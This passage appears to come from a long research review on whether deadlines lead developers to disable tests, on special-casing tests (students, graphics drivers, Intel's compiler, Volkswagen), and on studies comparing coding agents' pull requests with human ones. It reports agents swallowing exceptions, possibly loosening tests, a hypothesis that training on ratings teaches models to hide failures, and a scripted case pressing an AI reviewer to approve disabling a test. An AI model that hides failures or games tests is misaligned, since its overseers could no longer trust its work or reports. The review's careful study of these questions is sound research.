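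They then plotted how fast the debt grew or shrank each day and sorted each curve between consecutive releases by its shape. In a "valley", for instance, growth slows after one release and speeds up again towards the next. Two researchers checked the sorting and agreed almost perfectly.

| Project | Releases | Contributors | Faster growth of debt before releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Monthly | 6,976 | Yes |
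| Ansible | Twice a year | 5,566 | Yes |
| Home Assistant | Monthly | 4,021 | Yes |
| Kubernetes | Three times a year | 3,757 | Yes |
| Django | Monthly | 2,614 | No |
| Go | Twice a year | 2,168 | No |
| Jenkins | Weekly | 795 | No |
| Eclipse | Four times a year | 180 | No |

Even in the first four projects, the pattern wasn't universal. A valley appeared in 56% of the intervals between releases in Home Assistant and in 50% in GitLab and Ansible. In Kubernetes, 74% of the intervals had a peak, usually close to the release.

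Release frequency doesn't explain the split, since Home Assistant, GitLab and Django all release monthly. Edbert and colleagues suggest that mature projects manage their debt better and that large teams find it harder to coordinate before a release. Their sample doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the four projects with the pattern are the youngest and have the most contributors.

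Part of the rise may come from developers writing more code just before releases. They made unusually many commits in the week before 63% of GitLab's releases, 53% of Home Assistant's and 48% of Kubernetes's. More new code brings more code smells even if each line is as good as usual, and the researchers deliberately did not divide the debt by the amount of code. Ansible showed no such increase in commits, but its percentages seem to be based on only about six intervals.

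Edbert and colleagues found no evidence that the deadlines caused the debt, and they name other influences, including developers who put off a failing test until a later session. Their measure combines many kinds of fault, so it can't show whether disabled tests or empty handlers were among them. A regular schedule is also a mild deadline, because a feature that misses one Home Assistant release can go into the next a month later. A company that has promised a customer delivery by Friday doesn't have that option. The researchers recommend repeating the study on closed-source projects with strict deadlines.

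### Do developers disable tests to meet a deadline?

The usual story is that a test blocks the build just before a release, so somebody switches it off and promises to deal with it later. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a scripted version in which a release owner presses an AI reviewer to approve switching off the test. Because the scenario is scripted, it is evidence only that the story is familiar.

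There are reasons to believe that deadlines lead developers to disable tests. Practitioners told Habchi and colleagues that flaky tests do the most damage when an urgent fix is waiting to go out, and two respondents in Gruber and Fraser's survey complained that flaky tests put them under pressure by blocking their work or forcing last-minute changes. Disabling the test is the quickest way to continue in those situations.

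Kim and colleagues also suggest, in the introduction to their study of disabled Java tests, that deadlines play a part, but none of the reasons they found is a deadline. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems. A developer who writes "disabled until the delivery bug is fixed" in a commit message explains what is wrong with the test, but not why they merged the change before fixing the bug. The reason could be a release the next morning. Developers also gave no reason for about a tenth of the tests.

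So the claim is plausible and untested. Testing it would not require asking anybody, because version histories record the date of every commit and projects publish the dates of their releases. Kim and colleagues have already found 949 commits that disabled tests, among 122,000 in 15 projects. A researcher could proceed like this:

1. Collect the planned date of each release. The actual date won't do, because a failing test can delay a release, and then the test has moved the deadline.
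2. Mark every commit made in the seven days before a planned release, the window that Edbert and colleagues used for bursts of activity.
3. Within each project, compare the share of commits that disable a test inside and outside those weeks.

The comparison has to be per commit. For example, a hypothetical project releases every 30 days and has 13,000 commits, 100 of which disable a test.

| | Last 7 days before a release | Other 23 days |
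|---|---|---|
| All commits | 4,550 | 8,450 |
| Commits that disable a test | 50 | 50 |
| Share that disable a test | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Developers disable tests 3.3 times as often per day in the final week, partly because they make more commits overall. Per commit, the odds ratio is about 1.9, a much smaller but still clear effect.

The real data should be large enough to detect less than that. If 30% of all commits fell in the last week before a release, we would expect about 285 of the 949 disabling commits to fall there by chance, and seldom more than 313, so an excess of about a tenth would be detectable. The excess would actually have to be somewhat larger, because developers often disable tests in bursts and several of the 15 projects may have had no fixed schedule to compare with.

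Even if developers disabled tests at a higher rate before releases, that wouldn't prove they were cutting corners. Teams often run more tests then, so they find more flaky ones, and they may also use that week to tidy up. Duplicate tests can help distinguish tidying from deadline pressure, because a deadline gives developers no reason to rush to remove them. If the rate rises equally for duplicates and for tests that reveal real bugs, developers are probably cleaning up. If it rises only for tests that reveal real bugs, pressure is the better explanation.

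Postponed releases would provide even stronger evidence. When a project announces early enough that a release will be two weeks late, the deadline pressure shifts to the new date, while other effects tied to the calendar stay where they were. If deadlines are the cause, the extra disabled tests should shift to the new date too. The researcher would have to exclude releases delayed by failing tests.

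A study could use the same release dates to settle whether deadlines lead programmers to swallow errors. It would measure the share of new error handlers that are empty or only log the error, instead of the share of commits that disable a test. It would also need to count separately the handlers that a programmer accepted unchanged from the editor. A rise in those before a release would suggest that people were too busy to replace the template.

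## People who wrote code to pass one particular test

Special-casing leaves no label such as `@Ignore` to search for, so the evidence is individual cases that someone happened to notice, involving first-year students, chip makers and a car company. These cases show that people special-case tests, sometimes on a large scale, but not how often they do it in ordinary programming.

### A constant that the programmer means to replace

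One form of special-casing is an accepted technique. Kent Beck, who popularised test-driven development, calls it "Fake It". In O'Reilly's *Green Bar Patterns*, a chapter of Beck's book on the method, the advice is to make a new test pass by returning a constant, and then to turn the constant gradually into an expression with variables. For the shop's order of two 12-euro books with 6 euros for delivery, the first version could be:

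```python
def total(order):
    return 30
```

This passes the test and is wrong for almost every other order. The programmer then writes out where the 30 came from:

```python
    return 12 + 12 + 6
```

Finally, each number gives way to the part of the order it stands for:

```python
    return sum(order.items) + order.delivery
```

The detour keeps the test passing throughout, so if a step breaks something, the last small edit is to blame.

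Beck also doesn't consider a test done until the faking has ended. In O'Reilly's *Make It*, another chapter of the book, a function that should add sums of money returns a fixed $10, and its test adds $5 and $5. Beck regards the $10 as a copy of the test's data that has to be removed. In *Canon TDD*, Beck lists two mistakes that defeat the purpose: deleting assertions, and pasting the program's own output into the test as the expected value. The repair tool ReAssert can suggest the second.

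The only difference between `return 30` and the special case for order number 7 is what the programmer does next. A commit made halfway through "Fake It" looks the same as gaming, so a study of special-casing should look at merged code.

### Students and automatic graders

The best counts come from university courses in which software marks the students' programs and stores every version. Kratzke, in *Smart Like a Fox* (2019), examined two first-semester Java courses with 192 students and 3,344 submissions. One exercise asked for a function that counts how often a character occurs in a text, ignoring case. The grader's report showed students the inputs it had tried and the answers it expected. Kratzke's example of a special-cased answer, shortened and translated into Python, looks like this:

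```python
def count_char(c, s):
    if c == "a" and s == "Abc":
        return 1
    if c == "x" and s == "ABC":
        return 0
    if c == "!" and s == "!!!":
        return 3
    return 42
```

To find such answers, Kratzke picked out suspicious submissions each week, such as those with unusually many conditions or a sudden jump to full marks, and read them by hand. Of the 105 tricks this turned up, 66 were special-casing. In another 31, students evaded the point of the exercise, for example by hiding an ordinary loop inside a function that was supposed to work by calling itself. The other eight are human precedents for tampering with the grader. In six of them, the submission called the teacher's solution, whose name appeared in a compiler error message, and in two it printed the line that the grader reads as a full mark.

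Kratzke estimates that about 15% of students used tricks like these, but warns against drawing quantitative conclusions. The warning is justified, because one of the samples consisted of submissions with many conditions, where special-casing is easiest to find. Kratzke also added checks during the term, which probably discouraged students from reusing the tricks.

Limiting the number of `return` statements didn't help much, because a student could join several conditions with "or". *Computing with CodeRunner at Coventry University* (2019) reports hiding some tests, and calls this essential to stop students from writing one large `if` statement with all the known inputs. Kratzke objects that students should know why they lost marks, and prefers random inputs, which no list of memorised answers can cover.

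Hiding the tests doesn't stop students from relying on the grader. In *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY* (2021), Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues describe a third-year course in which pairs of students could resubmit a project as often as they liked and keep their best mark. The researchers then introduced a permanent penalty equal to half of any drop in a pair's mark, but forgave each pair's worst drop.

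| | Before the penalty (163 pairs) | With the penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Submissions that lowered the mark | 8.5% | 2% |
| Pairs whose mark fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median mark | 97% | 96% |
| Average mark | 92% | 82% |

About a third of the students said the penalty made them test their own code more. Submissions may have fallen less than the figures suggest, because the earlier count includes uploads that students made only to share work with their partner. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that students had previously gamed the grader to inflate their marks, but they call this conjecture, and they didn't look for hard-coded answers. Their results show trial and error, which is a different habit from special-casing.

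Code can also fit its tests too closely without any intent to cheat. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), used programs from a beginners' course in which students learned only how many tests they had passed. When the researchers ran the students' corrected programs on a second set of tests, many of the programs failed at least one. The students had missed some cases, but they couldn't have copied the expected answers because they had never seen them.

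Smith and colleagues also tried two automatic repair tools, which delete and copy lines of code until the tests pass. The tools' repairs did about as well as the students' on the second set of tests, with no significant difference. In one exercise, a function had to return the middle of three numbers. A student's faulty version passed six of the instructor's seven tests. One of the tools, working from a different set of six tests, changed the function until it passed all six, but the result passed only five of the instructor's seven. So a failure on hidden tests is a reason to check the code for special-casing but doesn't prove it, whether the code comes from a student, a tool or a language model.

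### Graphics drivers that looked for a name

A driver is software that lets other programs use a graphics card. Around 2001, reviewers compared cards partly by how many frames per second each drew in the game Quake III Arena. According to Slashdot's *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?*, testers changed every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack" and ran both versions on the same machine with an ATI card. The renamed game was about 15% slower.

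The driver had been recognising the game by its name. Weinand explains in *RADEON 8500* that it then automatically reduced the quality of the textures, the images that cover surfaces in the game. ATI removed this behaviour after harsh criticism. In *ATI's Radeon 8500*, Shimpi (2001) retested the card with a new driver and found that its image quality matched that of its Nvidia rival and that their speeds differed by less than 4%.

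ATI doesn't seem to have broken any written rule. Critics objected that it had made the trade-off secretly, so reviewers believed they were comparing cards doing the same work. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended the company, arguing that most Quake players sacrifice some texture quality for speed anyway. This defence has some force, because people did play Quake III and valued a faster game.

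3DMark03 is a program whose only purpose is to measure graphics cards. In 2003 the magazine ExtremeTech noticed that the program's images looked worse on Nvidia hardware. Futuremark, the program's developer, investigated and found eight instances of cheating that raised scores by up to 24.1% (The Register, 2003). Futuremark's *3DMark03 audit report* lists preset clip planes among the cheating methods. These are boundaries beyond which the card doesn't draw. The benchmark's camera follows the same path every time, so a driver can skip whatever the camera will never see. In a game, where the player chooses where to look, parts of the scene would be missing.

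Futuremark released a patch that stopped the drivers from detecting the benchmark (McGuire, 2003, *3DMark03 Patch 330 Released*). Futuremark required every card to do the same amount of work, but a driver could use more efficient code if the image was exactly what the developer intended. ATI then admitted that it had tuned its own drivers for the benchmark and promised to remove the tuning, according to The Register's *ATI admits it 'optimised' drivers for 3DMark 03*.

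Less than two weeks after releasing the patch, Futuremark withdrew the accusation of cheating in a joint statement with Nvidia. The drivers' behavior had not changed, so whether a count of cheating cases based on official findings included this one would depend on when someone compiled it.

### A compiler that knew the benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes a set of programs for measuring processor performance, and computer makers submit their results. Those results also depend on the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions and optimizes them for speed.

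In April 2023 SPEC (2023) published a result for a server made by xFusion, which had used Intel's 2022 compiler. By the end of January 2024 SPEC had attached a notice to the result, saying that the compiler used prior knowledge of the code and data of one benchmark, xalancbmk, to perform "a transformation that has narrow applicability". SPEC cited its rule 1.4, under which it encourages optimizations that help many programs, and announced that it would publish no more results that relied on this optimization. It kept the old results for reference. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results carry the notice. The notice doesn't explain how SPEC discovered the problem.

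The effect on a server's overall score was probably modest, because that score is the geometric mean of ten benchmark results (the tenth root of their product). If the trick had made xalancbmk 20% faster, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have raised the overall score by about 1.8% (1.2 to the power of 0.1 is about 1.018), from 277 to the 282 that xFusion's server scored. Those five points can still matter if a competitor's server scores 280.

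This case differs from the students' in two ways. First, SPEC objected that a buyer would expect similar speed from other programs and not get it, but it didn't claim that the compiler produced wrong results. Second, xFusion, the company that submitted the score, hadn't written the special case. It may not have known about it, since it only had to use a compiler that anyone could obtain.

### Volkswagen's two modes

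The best-known case is the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. In the American emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised this test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

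Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen eventually admitted what the software did. American law explicitly bans such "defeat devices". The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, so its intent is not in doubt, whereas outsiders can only infer intent in most of the other cases.

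The software resembles the shop's special case for order number 7, but it responded to a pattern of conditions instead of one exact input. A slightly different test is therefore less likely to expose it, since any car on rollers with its steering wheel straight may match the pattern.

### A precedent without a rate

In each abuse, a score mattered to the people involved and they knew something about how it came about.

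| Case | What the score was worth | What they could know about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Course credit | Inputs and expected answers |
| Graphics drivers | Good reviews and sales | The program's name and, in 3DMark03, the camera's path |
| Intel's compiler | Better published results for servers with Intel processors | The benchmark's code and data |
| Volkswagen | Permission to sell the cars | The test procedure |

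They also had little or no power to change the test. A student can't edit the grader without tampering, and a car maker can't rewrite a government's test procedure. A programmer who works on both a product and its tests can usually loosen or disable a test, which takes less effort than writing code to recognise its inputs. Special-casing may therefore be rarer in everyday development than in these cases, and more tempting wherever somebody else controls the tests.

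These cases can't confirm that hypothesis, since they came to light because a score mattered enough for somebody to check. The incentives also don't explain everything. Kratzke estimates that about 85% of students didn't trick the grader, although they had the same reason to do so as those who did.

The large numbers don't measure how often engineers write such code either, because the 2,600 SPEC results and the millions of Volkswagen cars each come from a few decisions by a few teams, copied many times. Nobody knows how many other compilers or device drivers contain similar undiscovered code, or how many engineers refused to write it.

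Beck's idea of duplicated data suggests a way to estimate how often people write code to pass one particular test in ordinary projects. A program could search merged code for conditions that compare an input with a specific value, such as `order.id == 7`, and check whether the same value appears in a test. Somebody would then have to read the matches, because some would be legitimate. For example, if a shop offers free delivery above 50 euros, the number 50 belongs in both the code and the tests. The search would find special cases like those Kratzke's students wrote, but miss ones as indirect as Volkswagen's. It would work equally well on code written by people and by models.

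## Human and agent contributions compared in public repositories

Since 2025, coding agents have contributed enough to public projects for researchers to compare their work with people's. In one comparison of 1,910 files, hidden exceptions were more common in the agents' files than in the human ones, but the study did not count the files' exception handlers. Pull requests involving an agent added tests more often, and deleted them less often, than other pull requests in the same project.

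Both results depend on how researchers identify human-written code and what they compare it with. In the testing data, one of the main differences almost disappears when all the projects are pooled.

### Telling agent code from human code

Most researchers identify agents' contributions by the traces they leave in a project's records. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.25 million commits from 2025 for authors and co-authors with names such as "claude", "cursor" and "copilot". They checked 500 of the matches by hand, and all were correct.

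Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, called a pull request "agent-supported" if an agent had opened it, if it carried an agent's label, or if its branch name began with a prefix such as `copilot/`. If none of these applied, they looked for an agent among the commits' listed authors and co-authors. They ignored commits that changed no Java code, so an agent that had only edited documentation didn't count. They also excluded the work of ordinary bots, which would have distorted the human group.

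These methods miss any use of AI that leaves no trace, such as when a developer pastes code from a chat window or deletes the line that names the agent as co-author. The 500 correct matches show that commits labelled as agents' work are labelled correctly, but not how many others the search missed. Hora and Robbes chose 2,168 repositories because each contained a settings file or folder for a coding agent, yet only 1,219 had a commit with an agent's name on it. In each of the other 949, either nobody used the agent to make commits that year or its work is in the "human" group.

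Milanese and colleagues warn that hidden AI code can make the two groups look less alike as well as more alike. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of agents' pull requests include tests and 45% of people's do, and that a fifth of the supposedly human group comes from agents. If the hidden fifth is like other agent work, the measured human rate will be 48%, and the gap will shrink from 15 percentage points to 12. But developers may leave no trace mainly when they use a model for a quick fix. If only 20% of the hidden pull requests include tests, the human rate falls to 40% and the gap grows to 20 points.

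A trace also doesn't show how much of a change the agent wrote. The agent may have written all of it or only three lines, and a developer may have rewritten the rest. The studies therefore compare people working with agents against people who apparently worked without them.

Researchers have tried other ways round the problem, each with its own cost:

- Human code from before 2022 is unlikely to contain agents' work, but it's also older, so a difference may reflect changing habits or tools.
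- A classifier can guess the author from the code itself. Mao and colleagues combined one with simpler rules in a large 2026 study, but then every result depends on how good the guesses are.
- Researchers can ask a model to write the code themselves. They then know who wrote it, but the model isn't working in a real project.
- They can compare whole projects before and after the adoption of an agent. Milanese and colleagues cite a study of this kind by He and colleagues, in which projects that adopted Cursor sped up for a while and had a lasting increase in warnings from code-checking tools.

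### Why the work has to match

Even with perfect labels, a comparison can mislead if agents and people do different kinds of work. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined pull requests in AIDev, a public collection of agents' contributions to GitHub. OpenAI's agent Codex touched test files in 55% of its pull requests for new features but in only 8% of those for documentation. At those rates, a contributor whose pull requests were 90% features and 10% documentation would touch test files in about 50% of them, while one who split evenly between the two would do so in about 32%. A researcher who ignored the type of task might conclude that the first contributor cares more about testing.

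Comparisons also depend on the date and size of the pull requests. The share of Codex's pull requests that touched tests rose from 31% in May 2025 to 58% in July. Large changes include tests more often than small ones. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the median pull request with tests changed 1,736 lines, and the median one without tests changed 183.

### A scanner for hidden failures

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, built a scanner with 15 checks for code that continues after a failure and hides it. Thirteen of the checks run automatically and two need a human reviewer. Parris gives an example of what the scanner is meant to catch, which looks like this when adapted to the online shop:

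```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.insert("orders", order)
        return {"status": "ok"}
    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not save order")
        return {"status": "ok"}
```

The caller receives "ok" whether or not the shop has saved the order.

For the main comparison, Parris took 955 files from agents' pull requests in AIDev and 955 from human pull requests, matched by language (Python, JavaScript or TypeScript) and file size. The scanner reported 415 serious findings in the agent files (0.435 per file) and 231 in the human files (0.242 per file). The agents' rate was 2.3 times the human rate in Python, 1.9 times in JavaScript and 1.4 times in TypeScript.

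"Serious" covers more than swallowed errors, such as switches that turn off a safeguard and repeated database writes with nothing to prevent duplicates, so the results for individual checks are more useful here.

| What the check looks for | Failures in agent files | Failures in human files |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed or neutralised exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Safeguards relaxed outside the live system | 23 | 13 |
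| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |
| Poor results presented as if they were normal | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Return values such as `None` that could mean a failure or simply "nothing found" | 30 | 32 |

The agents did clearly worse than humans on exceptions, but the two were about equal on fallbacks and ambiguous return values. Together, those two categories come closest to code that hides a database failure by returning `None` or an empty list.

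The table seems to count files that failed a check at least once. Fallbacks appear to be the only findings the scanner rates as minor, and it reported 65 minor findings in the agent files but only 33 fallback failures. If the table does count files, 28% of the agent files and 19% of the human files hid at least one exception, an odds ratio of about 1.6.

These shares are less sensitive to outliers than the 0.435 and 0.242, because one bad file can add dozens of serious findings but only one failing file. In a pilot with 300 files each from people and agents, one file accounted for 22 of the 32 serious findings in human TypeScript. Including that file made people appear to write worse TypeScript than agents, when they otherwise appeared to write better TypeScript.

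### What could explain the gap in exceptions

Parris didn't count handlers, so the gap may exist because agents wrote more handlers, not because their handlers were more likely to hide exceptions. If hidden exceptions were scattered at random among handlers, at the same rate for agents and humans, agent files with about one and a half times as many handlers would produce the same 28% and 19%.

The 955 agent files came from 135 repositories, about seven from each, and the human files came from 279, about three from each. Files in one repository tend to share authors, conventions and copied code, so seven of them carry less information than seven from different repositories. Parris reports no confidence interval for the comparison. The two sets also differed in what the software did, and a program that constantly calls web servers needs more handlers than one that does arithmetic.

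The Python results suggest that the choice of files has a large effect. In the pilot, agent files averaged 0.11 serious findings and human files averaged 0.12. In the main comparison, the human average was similar, at 0.13, but the agent average was 0.29, even though both sets of agent files came from AIDev.

Parris also designed the checks after seeing agents write this kind of code in six company systems. A scanner built that way is good at finding the ways agents tend to hide failures but may miss ways that people prefer. The paper labels an example much like the one above "AI-typical" and one that raises an exception "human-typical", but people also write plenty of handlers that log a failure and carry on. However, the scanner didn't simply report more of everything in agent code, since people did worse on background tasks.

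Parris proposes the *Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis* as a cause. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. A rater who runs a program and sees it crash will probably mark it down, but may give a better mark to one that swallows the error and prints something. Over many rounds of training, the model could learn to write code that doesn't visibly fail.

The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. A model could also swallow errors because the human code it learned from does, because it was told to write "robust" code, or because it adds handlers where a person would have let the exception propagate. If the hypothesis were right, agent code should also contain more fallbacks, since a fallback avoids a crash just as an empty handler does, but Parris found no excess of fallbacks. A proper test would give a model the same programming tasks before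 and after the training with human ratings, and count the error-hiding handlers each time. Parris lists this as future work.

In a smaller trial, Parris asked a language model to review some of the code that the scanner had flagged. On two files where the scanner reported seven and eight failed checks, the model passed every check, and on a third it agreed with five of the seven reported failures. Parris sees this as the same tendency to suppress failure. But the scanner's rules are rough, and the model may sometimes have been right that a flagged handler was harmless. A person would have to read the three files to settle this.

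### The same function written twice

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) avoided the problem of attribution by having models write code for the study. They collected functions from more than 34,000 public repositories and gave each function's docstring, the programmer's description of it inside the code, to models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. This produced 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C, each containing a human and a model version of the same function.

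The models' functions had roughly half as many lines and branches as the human ones. Human code had more of the problems typical of old software that many people have changed, while the models' code had more repetitive problems, such as unused parameters. The models' code also had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but fewer serious memory errors in C. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, still produced defects in about two thirds of 600 tasks, although the researchers had chosen tasks prone to them.

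The difference in length affects any count of swallowed errors, because the same number of empty handlers in half as many lines is double the rate per line. Shorter functions with fewer branches may also contain fewer handlers, which would be evidence against the idea that Parris's agents did worse because they wrote more handlers. But Parris compared whole files of similar size, so the two results don't contradict each other.

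Improta and colleagues also worry that such compressed code leaves out error handling and unusual cases. A missing handler is a different fault from an empty one, because a missing handler doesn't hide the exception.

The pairs control for the task better than any sample of pull requests, but they leave out most of an agent's working conditions. A docstring for `save_order` might say only "Save an order in the database." The human programmer could see which exceptions the database raises and how `checkout` handles them, while the model wrote its version without this information. A coding agent in a real project can look it up, run the tests and revise its code.

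### How pooling projects can hide a difference

Milanese and colleagues provide much better evidence on tests. They collected 114,134 merged pull requests, dated January 2025 to April 2026, from 391 Java repositories. Of these pull requests, 18,375 were agent-supported. Each repository had at least ten pull requests with agent support and ten without.

With all projects pooled, 60.1% of the agent-supported pull requests and 59.4% of the human ones changed test code. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of four languages, also pooled projects and found a small difference, 42.9% against 40.0%. Taken alone, these pooled figures suggest that agents hardly change how often developers test.

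That conclusion can be wrong even if every number is right. For example, one project might rarely test its code and use agents a lot, while another tests nearly everything and uses agents less.

| Pull requests that change tests | Agent-supported | Human |
|---|---|---|
| First project | 240 of 600 (40%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Second project | 360 of 400 (90%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

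In each project, the agent-supported pull requests change tests more often, by 10 percentage points. When the projects are pooled, the two groups look identical because most of the agents' work is in the project where pull requests seldom change tests. If the agents had made 900 of their 1,000 pull requests in the first project, and people had made 900 of theirs in the second, the pooled figures would be 45% for agents and 75% for people. People would then appear to change tests more often, even though neither group's habits within each project had changed. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

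To avoid it, Milanese and colleagues fitted a statistical model that compares pull requests within each repository:

log-odds of changing tests = *a* + *b* × agent + *c* × log(size)

Here "agent" is 1 for an agent-supported pull request and 0 for a human one. Each repository has its own *a*, which reflects how often people there change tests, and its own *b*, the difference an agent's involvement makes. The last term adjusts for the size of the pull request, since the median agent-supported pull request changed 93 lines of Java and the median human one changed 52. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the average *b* gives the odds ratio.

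The odds ratio was 1.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.46 to 1.88. In a typical repository, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed tests, compared with 45.8% of human ones. The raw percentages are consistent with the model, with agent-supported pull requests changing tests more often in 272 of the 391 repositories and less often in 114. This difference was not visible in the pooled figures because the agents did more of their work in projects that test less, as in the invented example.

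The odds ratio varies widely around the average. The model's estimates imply that it lies between 0.24 and 11.33 in 95% of repositories, so agents are associated with much less testing in some projects and far more in others. The difference was smallest where people already tested nearly everything. Most of the repositories were small and young, with a median of three contributors and a median age of 1.3 years, so they have little in common with Hadoop or Eclipse.

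### More added tests and fewer deleted ones

The researchers also sorted test changes by type, because a change can improve a test or remove it. For pull requests of the same size in the same repository, the odds of adding a test were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high when an agent was involved. The odds of modifying an existing test were lower (0.70 to 0.76 times as high), as were the odds of deleting one.

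| Kind of test | Human pull requests that delete one | Agent-supported pull requests that delete one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in a pull request that changes only tests | 8.1% | 4.6% | 0.51 |
| Tests that call product code changed in the same pull request | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.77 |
| Other tests in a pull request that also changes product code | 7.2% | 4.6% | 0.61 |

The gap is smallest in the second row, where deletion is often unavoidable because the feature is gone. In the other rows, people may be removing tests that have lost their purpose, which agents seem to do less. Both studies of deleted Java tests found that most of the tests people delete are obsolete, so the agents' lower deletion rate isn't purely good. A project whose agents rarely delete tests may gradually fill up with ones that nobody needs.

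The earlier pooled study reported a much larger difference in the same direction. In a sample of pull requests that changed tests, 0.9% of the agent-supported ones deleted a test alongside a change to product code, compared with 4.8% of the human ones (odds ratio 0.18). The odds ratio is based on only 3 agent-supported and 14 human pull requests that did this.

The additional tests don't seem to be padding. Of the new tests in agent-supported pull requests, 6.4% contained no check of their own, compared with 10.6% in human pull requests. Part of that gap may arise because people more often put their checks in a separate helper function, which the count ignored. The researchers ran the test suites in 95 of the repositories and found no clear difference in how much of the new product code the tests covered (51.3% for agents and 48.1% for people).

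### Disabled and loosened tests in the same data

Agents could disable or loosen inconvenient tests instead of deleting them, so a low deletion rate doesn't show that they leave those tests alone. None of the three types of change is specific to disabling. The researchers compared each test before and after the pull request and ignored comments, so a commented-out test would count as deleted. A test marked `@Disabled` would presumably count as modified, as would a test with any harmless edit.

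The method also cannot distinguish loosening an assertion from correcting it. Replacing `total == 30` with `total > 0` counts as one assertion removed and one added, and so does replacing 30 with the correct new price. Agents removed or rewrote at least one assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, and people did so in 13.9%. Agents added or rewrote at least one in 23.5% of theirs, compared with 19.6% for people.

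The researchers counted the modified tests that lost every check they had, the crudest kind of loosening. This happened to 458 tests in agent-supported pull requests (0.79% of those modified) and 1,658 in human ones (0.49%). The agents' rate was higher in the pooled figures, but the result was reversed in the model that compares within repositories, with an odds ratio of 0.008 in favour of the agents.

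Milanese and colleagues don't accept either as a general finding, because a few projects account for most of the losses. Agents removed all the checks clearly more often than people did in seven repositories, and clearly less often in none. Some of these cases may also be harmless because the checks were moved to a helper function, but somebody would have to read the 458 tests to find out.

All of this describes merged pull requests. If an agent deletes a failing test and a reviewer objects, the agent or a developer may restore it before the merge, or the project may reject the whole change. Either way, the deletion doesn't appear in the data. In Haque and colleagues' sample, projects merged 85% of Codex's completed pull requests with tests, but only 57% of those from GitHub's Copilot and 44% of those from Devin. In 59% of Devin's pull requests with tests, a test file was modified again after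 the first submission, though it's unclear from the records whether the agent or a person did this.

The reviews may not have been thorough. The median agent-supported pull request in the Java data was merged after 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for a human one. In a project with three contributors, that may be enough time to review 93 lines carefully, but the owner may also have merged them without reviewing them.

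### Tests with stand-ins for the real parts

A mock is an object that takes the place of a real component during a test. The shop could use one to test `save_order` without a database:

```python
def test_save_order():
    with patch.object(database, "insert") as insert:
        save_order(Order(id=7, items=[12, 12], delivery=6))
        insert.assert_called_once()
```

The test is fast and doesn't depend on whether the database is busy. But it checks only that `save_order` called `insert` once, so it passes even if the total is wrong or the real database would reject the order. Kent Beck, whom Hora and Robbes quote, has complained that a language model sometimes uses a mock for no apparent reason when the real object would work.

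Hora and Robbes looked for mocks in commits that changed test files by searching the added lines for names containing words such as "mock", "fake" and "stub". Of the 100 results they checked, 94 were correct. Agents added mocks in 36% of their 11,035 test commits, and other authors in 26% of 158,326, an odds ratio of about 1.6.

These figures are pooled too, and most of the difference disappears in some projects. The researchers compared agents with other authors within each repository. In repositories where agents had made 10 to 49 commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for other authors, a difference the researchers call negligible. Where agents had made at least 50 commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, which they call a small effect. They didn't adjust for commit size, and a commit that adds more tests has more chances to include a mock.

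In Java, Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference between agents and people in how often a new test created a mock (odds ratio 0.85, confidence interval 0.61 to 1.19). They adjusted for test length and counted only mocks created inside the test, so they would have missed any shared by several tests. Agents may therefore use more mocks than people in JavaScript, TypeScript and Python, at least in projects that rely heavily on agents, but the difference is smaller than the 36% and 26% suggest.

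More mocks don't necessarily mean worse tests, particularly for error handling. An ordinary mock of the database never fails, so the handler in `save_order` never runs. But a mock is also the easiest way to make the database fail on purpose:

```python
def test_database_down():
    with patch.object(database, "insert", side_effect=DatabaseError):
        with pytest.raises(DatabaseError):
            save_order(Order(id=7, items=[12, 12], delivery=6))
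```

This test passes only if the exception escapes `save_order`, so an empty handler would make it fail. Hora and Robbes count the two tests the same way.

### Error handling that no test runs

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured how much of the agents' new code the tests reach. They ran the test suites for 213 Java and 1,664 Python merged pull requests from AIDev and recorded which added lines no test ran.

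| Lines that agents added | Missed by all tests, Java | Missed by all tests, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Inside try and catch constructs | 86.0% of 43 | 81.0% of 1,356 |
| Raising an exception | 67.5% of 80 | 82.3% of 536 |
| Calling a function or method | 36.7% of 403 | 73.6% of 4,516 |
| Assigning a value | 16.1% of 671 | 63.1% of 9,472 |

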